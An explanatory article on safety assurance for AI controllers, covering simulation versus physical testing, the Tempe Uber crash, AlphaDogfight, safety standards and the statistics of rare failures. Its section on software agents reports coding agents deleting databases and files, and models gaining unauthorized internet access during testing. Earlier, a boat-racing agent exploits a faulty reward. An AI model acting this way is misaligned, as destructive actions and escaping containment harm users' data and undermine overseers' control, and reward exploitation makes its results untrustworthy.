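# Safety assurance for AI that controls physical systems and AI that acts in simulated environments

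## Simulated environments, physical systems and the basic terms of safety assurance

Safety assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers have done this for decades on aircraft, train brakes and defibrillators. It becomes harder when software has learned its behaviour from data, because reviewers then have no written rules to read. Such software is called a controller, or usually a "policy" in robotics papers. It turns observations, such as camera images or a glucose reading, into actions, such as a steering command or a dose. Much of the evidence about controllers comes from simulated environments, which are worlds computed by software, where an action changes nothing outside the computation. The controller will eventually run a physical system, meaning equipment that moves, heats, doses or otherwise acts on the material world. The field's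 central problem is determining how far a result from simulation supports a conclusion about the equipment.

### Games, simulators and machines

A game, such as chess on a phone, is a simulated environment with its own rules and score. The chessboard does not represent anything else, so nobody has to check whether it is accurate, and all anyone wants from a chess program there is that it wins. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists game playing among the main uses of reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error from rewards and penalties, and gives the Go program AlphaGo as its example.

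A training simulator represents something in the real world. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's controller can practise in a simulated flat and run into chair legs many thousands of times before anyone switches the machine on. Each round of practice changes the controller. The two common training methods are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. Imitation learning fits the controller to an expert's demonstrations, as Santana (2025) explains for both robots and virtual characters in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*.

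Testers who use a simulator to assess a controller keep the controller fixed during the test. For example, they can simulate a child stepping out between parked cars and record whether the automatic braking software stops the car in time. CARLA is a widely used driving simulator, and the Bench2Drive benchmark uses it to test a controller on 220 routes, each built around one difficult situation.

The same simulator can be used for both training and testing, but its defects have different effects in each. If a training simulator gives the road too much grip, it produces a worse controller, which a later test may expose. The same defect in a test simulator produces a wrong test result, which goes undetected until somebody tries the machine. Using one simulator for both is riskier still, because the controller may have adapted to the defect that the test needed to reveal.

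A familiar example of a physical system under AI control is a car that steers itself along a motorway. Its grip depends on the actual road and tyres.

### The control loop

In all these settings, the controller works in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the standard formal version. At time step *t*, the world is in a state *s*ₜ, which covers everything relevant, such as positions, speeds and how wet the road is. The controller receives an observation *o*ₜ, which usually shows only part of the state, and returns an action *a*ₜ. The state and action determine the probability *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) of each possible next state, and the new state gives rise to the next observation.

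Under this description, real sensors can capture the observation or a simulation engine can render it, and physics can produce the next state or a program can compute it. Engineers can therefore move a controller from a simulator to a car, and can swap simulated and real parts of a test one at a time.

The loop complicates measuring errors because each error changes the controller's later inputs. If a car steers slightly too wide in a bend, its next camera image shows the road from a position that a good driver would not have been in. The right command is now different, and every later image depends on how the controller responds. Santana describes how errors can compound in a controller that learned from demonstrations. The expert rarely or never visited these off-course states, so the training data hardly cover them. The controller is therefore more likely to err there, and the next error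 carries it further from the training data. Santana's example is a robot that turns slightly wrong while avoiding obstacles and ends up in a dead end that no demonstration contained.

The expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the controller makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations like those the expert met. If an early mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes over *T* steps would be *T*ε. In the worst case, one mistake puts the controller in unfamiliar situations for good, and it errs at every step after that. The first mistake can happen at any of the *T* steps, with probability at most ε at each, and can lead to at most *T* mistakes, so the expected total can reach the order of *T*²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010)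 credits this bound to Ross and Bagnell. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred decisions (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), *T*ε is 0.1 mistakes and *T*²ε is 10.

The larger figure is an upper bound, and a controller can do better by using feedback to correct its errors, as a driver does when she notices the car drifting and steers back. Whether a learned controller does this depends on its training. If the expert also demonstrates what to do in the states that the learner reaches, the upper bound on mistakes grows only in proportion to *T*, or nearly so. Without such training, it is unwise to count on recovery. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) found that in imitation-trained controllers, fresh observations often stopped an error from growing but rarely made it shrink reliably.

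This is why engineers distinguish open-loop from closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the engineer replays a recording and compares the controller's output with what the expert did. The recording does not respond to the controller's output, so the test never exposes the controller to the consequences of its own actions (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, *Comfortably Stuck*, 2026). In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions change what it observes next. Open-loop tests are cheap, repeatable and useful for checking how well a controller fits recorded driving. But they cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators.

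### The vocabulary of safety

The National Academies take their basic definitions from an international guide to writing safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In an insulin pump, a glucose sensor that reads too high is a hazard, because the controller will respond with too much insulin. If the patient collapses as a result, that collapse is the harm. Risk combines how often the harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent minor injury can both be serious risks.

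No system has zero risk, so "safe" means that the risk is below a tolerable level. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public set that level through debate, and it depends on how the system is used. For example, people tolerate a different level of risk from an aircraft in military service than from the same aircraft in commercial service.

The operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. In driving it is called the operational design domain, and it can include limits on weather, place, time of day and traffic. The standard vocabulary entry for the term gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather, on a well-maintained road. Such limits come from the equipment. A camera may work poorly when the sun is low, and ice lengthens the stopping distance. Hawkins, in the University of York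 guidance *Defining the operating environment*, says the developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely inside the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control back to a human driver. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions, one remedy is to narrow them.

The operating domain also determines what a simulation must contain. If the domain includes low sun but the simulator doesn't model it, a thousand passed tests provide no evidence about driving into a sunset. Hawkins warns that a condition the developer forgot to list may drop out of the whole assurance process.

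Verification checks a system against its written requirements, for example that the brakes engage within half a second of a detection. Validation checks that a system meeting those requirements serves its real purpose, in this case that half a second is soon enough to protect a pedestrian. A system can pass one check and fail the other. The V-model, the traditional plan for safety-critical projects, runs from requirements through design to testing, and aims to catch errors early because late ones cost far more to fix. Simulation helps with this because it can start before the machine exists. Validating a simulator is a different task, which involves showing that the simulator is accurate enough for its purpose.

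A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The practice began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. Test reports alone are not a safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) requires the argument to be a separate piece of work, because someone has to show how each document supports the claim that no unreasonable risk remains. A simulated test is one item of evidence in a safety case, and the argument must explain why the test is relevant to the physical machine.

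Certification is a formal decision by an authorized body that a system meets a given set of requirements. The developer assembles the evidence, and the certifier judges whether it is enough.

### Tests that are partly real

Most of the interesting tests are neither fully simulated nor fully physical. Engineers can put a car's real control unit on a bench and feed it simulated camera images, or drive a real car around an empty track while its software receives virtual traffic. Tests that combine real software, hardware or a whole vehicle with a simulation of the rest are called in-the-loop tests. The term has little to do with "closed-loop", which concerns only whether actions affect later observations.

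In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) divide a driving test into six components and classify each one separately. They argue that simulation and reality are properties of these components, not of the whole experiment. The table applies their division to four typical tests.

| Component | Control unit on a bench | Real car, computed view | Real car, virtual pedestrians | Road test |
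|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario: road, weather, light | simulated | simulated | real | real |
| Actors: other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | simulated | simulated | simulated | real |
| Perception: sensors and what they deliver | simulated | simulated | mixed | real |
| Localization: estimate of the car's own position | simulated | real | real | real |
| Actuation: steering, brakes, motion of the car | simulated | real | real | real |
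| Control unit: driving software and its computer | real | real | real | real |

*Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) tests a real car with virtual pedestrians, so nobody has to stand in the road. The test used a two-seat electric car on a closed track, with a safety driver behind the wheel. When the car reached a trigger point, an onboard computer drew a pedestrian into the live camera images. It matched the light to the weather and time of day, added a shadow, and used measured depth to hide the figure behind any real object in front of it. The driving software received the altered images and either braked the real car or failed to. The study used a real car because simulators are hardest to trust under extreme braking. Tyre rubber can then break down and trap a film of water under the wheel, which a simulator may not model.

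Which parts to keep real depends on what the tester wants to learn. *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2020) put a combustion-engine Mazda and an electric Nissan Leaf into simulated traffic to study energy use, which required real cars but not real traffic. A single component can also be partly real and partly simulated. In *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), physical robots share an environment with vehicles that exist only in the CARLA simulator.

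Common labels leave out much of this detail. "Vehicle-in-the-loop" means that a test includes a physical vehicle, but it doesn't specify which other components are real. The label "real-world" can be incomplete too. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested one small car in four ways: wholly in software; as a physical car with fully simulated sensor data; as a physical car with virtual objects merged into its real sensor data; and as a physical car with no simulated data. In the two mixed setups, motion-capture cameras tracked the car and sent its position to the simulator, which kept the virtual car in step with the physical one. In all four, the driving software ran on a workstation rather than on the car, a sensible way to keep delays comparable. The "real-world" test therefore used a scale model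 in a room, controlled by an external computer.

Recorded footage of a street is real perception data, but no vehicle moves during the test and the system's outputs don't affect its later inputs.

The six components are specific to driving, but the method can be applied to other systems. A test of an insulin pump could connect a real pump and a real control chip to a simulated patient with simulated meals, and a reviewer would likewise want a list of which parts were real.

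### From a result in software to a claim about a machine

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the corresponding physical situation. It can mislead a tester in two ways. If conditions in the simulator are easier than in the real world, a car's controller can pass in simulation and fail on the road. This is false confidence, and it can put people in front of a car that will not stop. If the simulated conditions are harder, or the simulator has faults of its own, a test can show a failure that the car would never have. This is a false alarm, and it wastes engineers' effort on a problem that exists only in the simulation.

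If the only evidence that a car will stop for a pedestrian at dusk on a wet road is a pass in an all-software test, the claim depends on several assumptions. The perception software must respond to the simulated pedestrian much as it would to a real person at dusk, the braking model must match these tyres on this surface, and the car's own computer must be as fast as the one in the laboratory. A bench test with the real control unit checks the last assumption directly. A track test with the real car checks the braking, at least on that track on that day. Each step towards the physical machine removes an assumption but makes the test slower, more expensive and harder to repeat in many variations.

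What can be inferred from a simulated result about a particular machine in a particular operating domain depends on which components were real and how good the models of the others were. The quality of those models is described in terms of credibility, the degree to which evidence justifies trusting a simulator for one stated purpose. A simulator can be credible enough to compare two routes through traffic but far from credible enough to predict a skid.

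## What an error costs in a game, in a simulator and in a machine

The accuracy a simulator needs depends on how much harm a wrong result would do. A chess program that blunders loses a game and can start another, but a self-driving car that misjudges a pedestrian can kill her. The table compares the direct consequences of a controller's error in the three settings.

| | Game | Simulator | Physical system |
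|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Complete: restart | Complete: restart | Partial at best: a garage can replace a bumper, but some injuries are permanent |
| Worst direct result | A lost game | A wasted run | Death |
| People exposed | Players, who chose to play | Nobody | Users, staff and passers-by, some of whom never agreed to take part |
| Time to correct | Often as long as the player likes | As long as the engineer likes | Sometimes a second or two |
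| Pausing the world | Usually possible | Possible | Impossible, and some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot simply be switched off |
| Cost of another attempt | A little computing | A little computing, or a lot for a detailed model | Staff time, wear and the risk of harm |

The simulator column covers only the controller's errors. A simulated car that hits a simulated child injures nobody, and the engineers learn from it. But if the simulator's own errors give the engineers false confidence, the harm may occur months later on a real road.

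People near the same machine can differ in what they have consented to. A volunteer in an insulin-pump trial signs a form after a doctor explains the risks, and a test driver has accepted a job. A pedestrian on a test route usually has not agreed to any risk and may not know a test is under way, so a public authority has to weigh the risk on the pedestrian's behalf.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

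In August 2020, a learned controller beat a human expert at the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in simulated close-range air combat held by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Failure in the simulator did little harm, which helped make the victory possible. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the arena that their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built for the contest. An open-source program computed the flight of two F-16 fighters much faster than real time, and eight teams supplied software pilots.

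The winner, Falco, came from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland. Heron trained it by reinforcement learning for about five weeks, in billions of fights against a league of 102 other agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. A billion one-minute fights would take a real aircraft 1,900 years of continuous flying. The training also lost many simulated aircraft. Nine months before the final, the competing agents struggled just to fly. At one stage, Heron's agents dropped below the minimum permitted altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, and the team then trained them to avoid this.

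Falco's human opponent, call sign Banger, was an Air Force instructor with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He wore a virtual-reality headset and used replica controls. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) records that Falco won 5–0. Falco turned straight at him from the start and aimed head-on, and Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom. He lasted longest in the fifth fight, when he manoeuvred hard and took the combat down towards the minimum altitude.

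Some of the contest's conditions favoured the software. Falco received the exact position and motion of both aircraft at every moment, which DeMay and colleagues list among the contest's "unrealistic characteristics". This precision mattered a great deal because the simulation had no gun, and an aircraft did damage by holding its opponent inside a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long. At the cone's far end, an error of one degree in the opponent's estimated direction shifts the aim by about 50 feet, roughly the length of an F-16. Real sensors give noisy and delayed estimates, so aiming like Falco's would be harder in the air. Other conditions helped Banger, who felt none of the high acceleration of a real dogfight and could change tactics between fights, while the rules barred the software from learning during the event.

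The simulation also left out two safety limits. In training, US pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take shots at angles above 135 degrees. Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, and DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely broke the limits. The limits do not apply in war, but the Center for Public Integrity points out that keeping a distance is useful in combat too, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. Banger thought that years under the rules had made him reluctant to fly where Falco would.

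The 5–0 score is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce expert manoeuvring from exact information, but the contest did not measure whether Falco could fly safely near another aircraft. Javorsek spoke of a win "in this limited environment". DARPA planned to move on to small drones and then to full-size aircraft, and learned controllers have since flown the X-62A, a modified F-16.

### Agents that exploit a flaw

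Falco's close passes took advantage of a missing rule, but an agent can also exploit a badly chosen one. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described such a case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there indefinitely. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players.

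An agent rewarded only at the end of a fight or a race gets very little guidance, so developers often add points for intermediate steps that look useful. DeMay and colleagues warn that these extra points often encourage behaviour nobody intended. For their own agents, they relied mainly on a sequence of tasks that started easy and gradually approached the real contest.

In a game, an exploit of this kind is harmless because nobody uses the score to predict anything else. It makes safety evidence misleading when someone treats the score as a measure of how a physical machine will perform. Suppose a simulator's contact model lets a robot's fingers sink two millimetres into a box, which locks the box in place. A controller trained in this simulator may learn to grip this way, and the test report will show that it almost never drops anything, even though the real robot's fingers will slide off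 the box.

Such flaws matter more for trained controllers than their rarity suggests. If a simulator is wrong in one situation in a million, a hand-written controller will seldom encounter the flaw, but a learning agent that reaches it once and scores well will learn to return to it. A simulator's average accuracy is therefore little reassurance about a controller trained in it, and an unexpectedly high score is a reason to watch the replay. A viewer will easily spot a burning boat but may miss two millimetres of overlap between objects, which a second simulator with a different contact model, or a physical trial, is more likely to reveal.

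### Learning on hardware

Developers cannot let a controller fail a billion times on hardware, so they train it in ways that avoid most of those failures. Most commonly, they train it in simulation and then move it cautiously to the machine. They also use imitation learning, although its errors tend to compound. They can also train on records of past operation, but these give little information about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

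Some learning and testing still has to happen on the machine. Engineers limit the damage a failure can do by hanging a walking robot from a harness, capping a robot arm's force, or driving slowly on an empty track. For cars, the usual order is simulation, then closed tracks, then public roads with a human driver ready to take over, according to *Safety*, a textbook chapter on products that contain machine learning. In the last stage, the public's safety depends heavily on that driver.

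### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its driving software in the car, with one operator behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on its investigation, reconstructs the final seconds before impact from the car's data.

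| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternately | Stationary and travelling along the next lane, alternately |
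| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | In the car's lane; steering round her is no longer possible; a one-second block on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | Block ends; alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | none recorded | Operator takes the wheel |

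The car was already slowing slightly before the impact because it was approaching a planned right turn. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman early enough and the car reported no fault, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, even though she had been crossing the road for several seconds. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

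Uber had also limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more, the software waited one second before braking, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. If the collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

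The NTSB's figures suggest that the software, within its own limits, needed about 40 metres to stop the car. The car was nearly 50 metres from the woman when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, and about 22 metres from her when it detected an emergency. By then, it was about a second too late to stop before hitting her.

Two other protections failed. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. The operator was alone because Uber had removed the second crew member the previous autumn, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing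 factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. Arizona had no safety review for companies that wanted to test on its roads.

After the crash, both companies simulated what might have prevented it. Volvo tested 20 variations of the woman's walk with its own emergency braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the result shows that the car had time to brake if it recognized her, but not whether its camera would have recognized her at night. Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018. The software detected her 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Uber's engineers had changed that software in response to the crash, so the rerun is better evidence that they had fixed the known fault than that the car would handle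 a different crossing.

### Grading consequences

According to *Safety*, engineers usually rank hazards by risk, and rough categories such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are often enough to decide what to fix first. Some industries have formalized these categories.

The car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems, ISO 26262, rates each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure runs from 1 to 4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the fault could hurt someone. Controllability runs from 1, where at least 99 per cent of drivers could prevent the harm, to 3, where fewer than 90 per cent could. The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and checking. In the standard's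 table, ratings that add up to 7 give level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

When a car fails to brake for someone crossing away from a crosswalk, the level can depend heavily on one rating. Severity is 3, and exposure might also be 3, meaning that such crossings come up in 1 to 10 per cent of driving time. With an attentive driver, controllability could be 1, and the sum of 7 gives level A. If the driver is watching television, controllability is 3 and the level rises to C. Strictly, a crash like Tempe, where nothing in the car had broken, falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but do not perform well enough.

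Safety rules for industrial plants and aircraft define classes, each with a maximum failure rate. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, has four Safety Integrity Levels. For equipment in continuous use, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each higher level cuts the limit tenfold, down to one per 100 million hours at level 4. Rules for large passenger aircraft set the limit according to a failure's effect. A "major" failure, which sharply reduces safety margins, may occur at most about once per 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once per 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, and once per billion hours for a "catastrophic" failure, which could cause many deaths.

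Hourly failure rates suit parts that wear out or break at random, but they are awkward for learned controllers, whose errors depend mostly on the situation. A controller that always fails in low sun has a much lower failure rate in Scotland in a cloudy month than in Arizona.

### The same error rate in a game and in a fleet

Suppose a controller makes one serious error in every 50,000 episodes. This illustrative figure comes from Uber's fleet, which had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash, though one death is far too few to establish a rate.

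For a game agent, an episode is one match. If the agent plays a million matches a day, it loses 20 of them through serious errors, and hardly anyone notices. Over a billion training matches it makes 20,000 such errors, and the effects of each one end when the game restarts.

For a vehicle fleet, an episode is one trip. If 10,000 cars each make 20 trips a day, the fleet makes 200,000 trips a day. At one serious error per 50,000 trips, it makes four serious errors a day, or 1,460 a year. A demonstration of 100 trips would still have a 99.8 per cent chance of containing no serious errors.

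Not every serious error hurts someone. The expected number of injuries is roughly

trips × errors per trip × share of errors that nobody catches × injuries per uncaught error.

If an alert driver or a backup system catches 99 errors in 100, about 15 a year get through. If it catches nine in ten, 146 do. Developers can also reduce the last term, which they may overlook if they focus narrowly on error rates. *Safety* uses an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve may do more good. For a car, the equivalent could be a lower speed. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, its cars drove at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph.

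### Software agents with live access

A software agent that works on live accounts, files or networks can do real damage even though it has no body. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that a coding agent deleted the database in nine seconds. In another case, a coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. At that rate, more than 460 files a second, a person watching could hardly have stopped it before it did serious damage.

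Whether people can undo such an error depends on what they did beforehand. With a complete and recent backup, they may be able to restore a deleted database in an afternoon. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse case, in which months of work disappeared because the agent had access to the production server. No backup can reverse some actions, such as sending an email or leaking a medical record. The damage is usually to money, data or privacy, but it can become physical if the network controls equipment or if people act on the output. For example, an unsafe radiation dose recommended by a program can injure a patient if staff deliver it.

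Developers have safeguards here that car makers lack. They can give an agent read-only access, delay deletions by a day, or require a person to approve each payment.

These agents also make it harder to tell which environments are simulated. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test version. Backups restored only part of the data. The commands could have been the same in either database, and they were destructive only because this one held real data.

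An environment therefore counts as simulated only if it is isolated from live systems. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. In another case, Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing because someone had accidentally given them an internet connection, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

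## Setting a safety target and counting the tests it requires

Showing that a machine is safe enough first requires a numerical safety target to compare it with. The target also determines how much testing is needed, and for the rarest failures, no company could run enough tests.

### Choosing the target

An absolute target is a fixed failure rate, such as the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for large aircraft. It doesn't depend on how well people do the same job, and engineers can divide it among components. But someone has to pick the number, and the aircraft limit would be an odd choice for cars. If Americans average 30 mph, they drive roughly 3 million hours per road death, so a car held to one death per billion hours would have to be over 300 times safer than American drivers.

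Parity with a competent human requires the machine to do at least as well as a sober, attentive driver, the standard that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopts. Supporters of this standard argue that pedestrians should not have to face mistakes that a careful driver would avoid, even if drunk drivers make the average worse. The American robotaxi company Waymo tests its software in individual traffic conflicts against a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", but it cannot easily turn this comparison into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

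Improvement on the present average is easier to measure, because US states collect police crash reports and estimate the miles people drive. The humanitarian argument for this target is that if a fleet kills fewer people than the drivers it replaces, waiting for a better one means more deaths. Waymo, which would benefit from early deployment, cites modelling by the research organization RAND in which deploying slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

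Average safety can improve while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 90 vehicle occupants and 10 pedestrians a year, and a driverless fleet would kill 30 occupants and 20 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, but twice as many pedestrians would die, and they may never have ridden in the cars. This is a practical concern with learned software because, according to the National Academies, statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing better on common cases at the expense of rare ones. The remaining errors could therefore mostly affect wheelchair users, for example. A regulator can set a separate target for each group, but each target then needs its own evidence.

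### The zero-failure rule

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The expected number in *n* miles is λ*n*. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the probability of no failures is e^(−λ*n*). A tester whose car has driven *n* miles without a failure can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below λ if a car with rate λ would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record:

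e^(−λ*n*) ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

In their 2016 report for RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to the US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quoted this passage to fellow safety engineers four days after the Tempe crash. For the aircraft limit of one failure per billion hours, the rule requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying without a break about 340 years.

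Both figures assume that the test has no failures. If one death occurs, the tester needs about 435 million miles to reach the same confidence. A car that is safer than human drivers can also fail the test by chance. A car twice as safe has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74 per cent chance.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent lower death rate. Human drivers would cause about 55 deaths over that distance and the safer cars about 44, but a count of 44 routinely varies by six or seven through chance alone. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That is true,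 but with 44 expected deaths the Gaussian is a close approximation, so a more accurate distribution would hardly change RAND's estimate.

Setting separate targets for groups also increases the mileage needed. If a group accounts for one in 20 road deaths, the zero-failure rule requires 20 times as many miles, or 5.5 billion, to show parity for that group.

### Failures too rare to test for

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the classic argument that testing cannot establish such rates. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than the aircraft limit. A system that just meets it fails once in 10 billion hours on average. With one copy on test, the expected wait for a failure is 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies it is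 still 114 years, and these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Engineers fix each fault they find and use a "reliability growth model" to extrapolate the falling failure rate and predict how the final version will perform. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first bug fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, their requirement allows about three failures per million billion inputs. Extrapolating the trend, they predicted that the program would meet this requirement after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

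Faster testing helps some systems. By Butler and Finelli's formula, the expected test time is

*D* = *R* × *K* × *t* / *P*,

where *R* is the time it takes to test one input, *K* the number of inputs per hour of operation, *t* the length of the mission in hours and *P* the permitted probability of failure per mission. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so *K* is large. An insulin pump that chooses a dose every five minutes has a much smaller *K*. If a simulator can test one dose in a tenth of a second, the same requirement takes 380 years on one computer and two weeks on 10,000. This is much of the appeal of simulation, but the total is relevant only if the simulated patients respond as real ones do. Something also has to check every answer, which Butler and Finelli warn often takes longer than producing it.

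Redundancy is another possible way to reduce the testing required. If two components each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. This reasoning works well for hardware that wears out. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify it for separately written programs, because experiments cannot confirm that the programs fail independently at such low rates. Two neural networks trained on the same images may well miss the same pedestrian, in which case their failures are not independent.

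Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by working out how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. If a tester starts with no view about the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The odds are therefore only even that the system will run as long again without failing. To be confident about a billion hours, the tester must either run the system for a comparable time or have strong grounds for confidence before starting. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest level, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

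### Bringing in other evidence

One reply is that developers always have some grounds for confidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange among safety engineers, argues that nobody would develop a car without "abundant precautions", and that the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds to what those precautions already justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to work this out. The assessor states one limited belief, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure, before any driving, that a car is at least ten times safer than the human rate λ. The worst case that fits this belief is a 90 per cent chance that the car's rate is exactly λ/10 and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above λ. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is the safer kind are

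9 × e^(0.9λ*n*) to 1.

The odds reach 19 to 1, or a probability of 95 per cent, at 76 million miles rather than 275 million. Someone who starts only 50 per cent sure needs 300 million miles, so in that case the method doesn't reduce the miles required.

A great deal depends on the opening figure of 90 per cent, and there is reason to doubt it. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that intensive, expensive analyses showing accidents to be improbable enough for authorization are often wrong, and that bad intent is not the cause. A regulator should ask where the 90 per cent came from, because a figure based mostly on simulated tests can be no better than the simulator.

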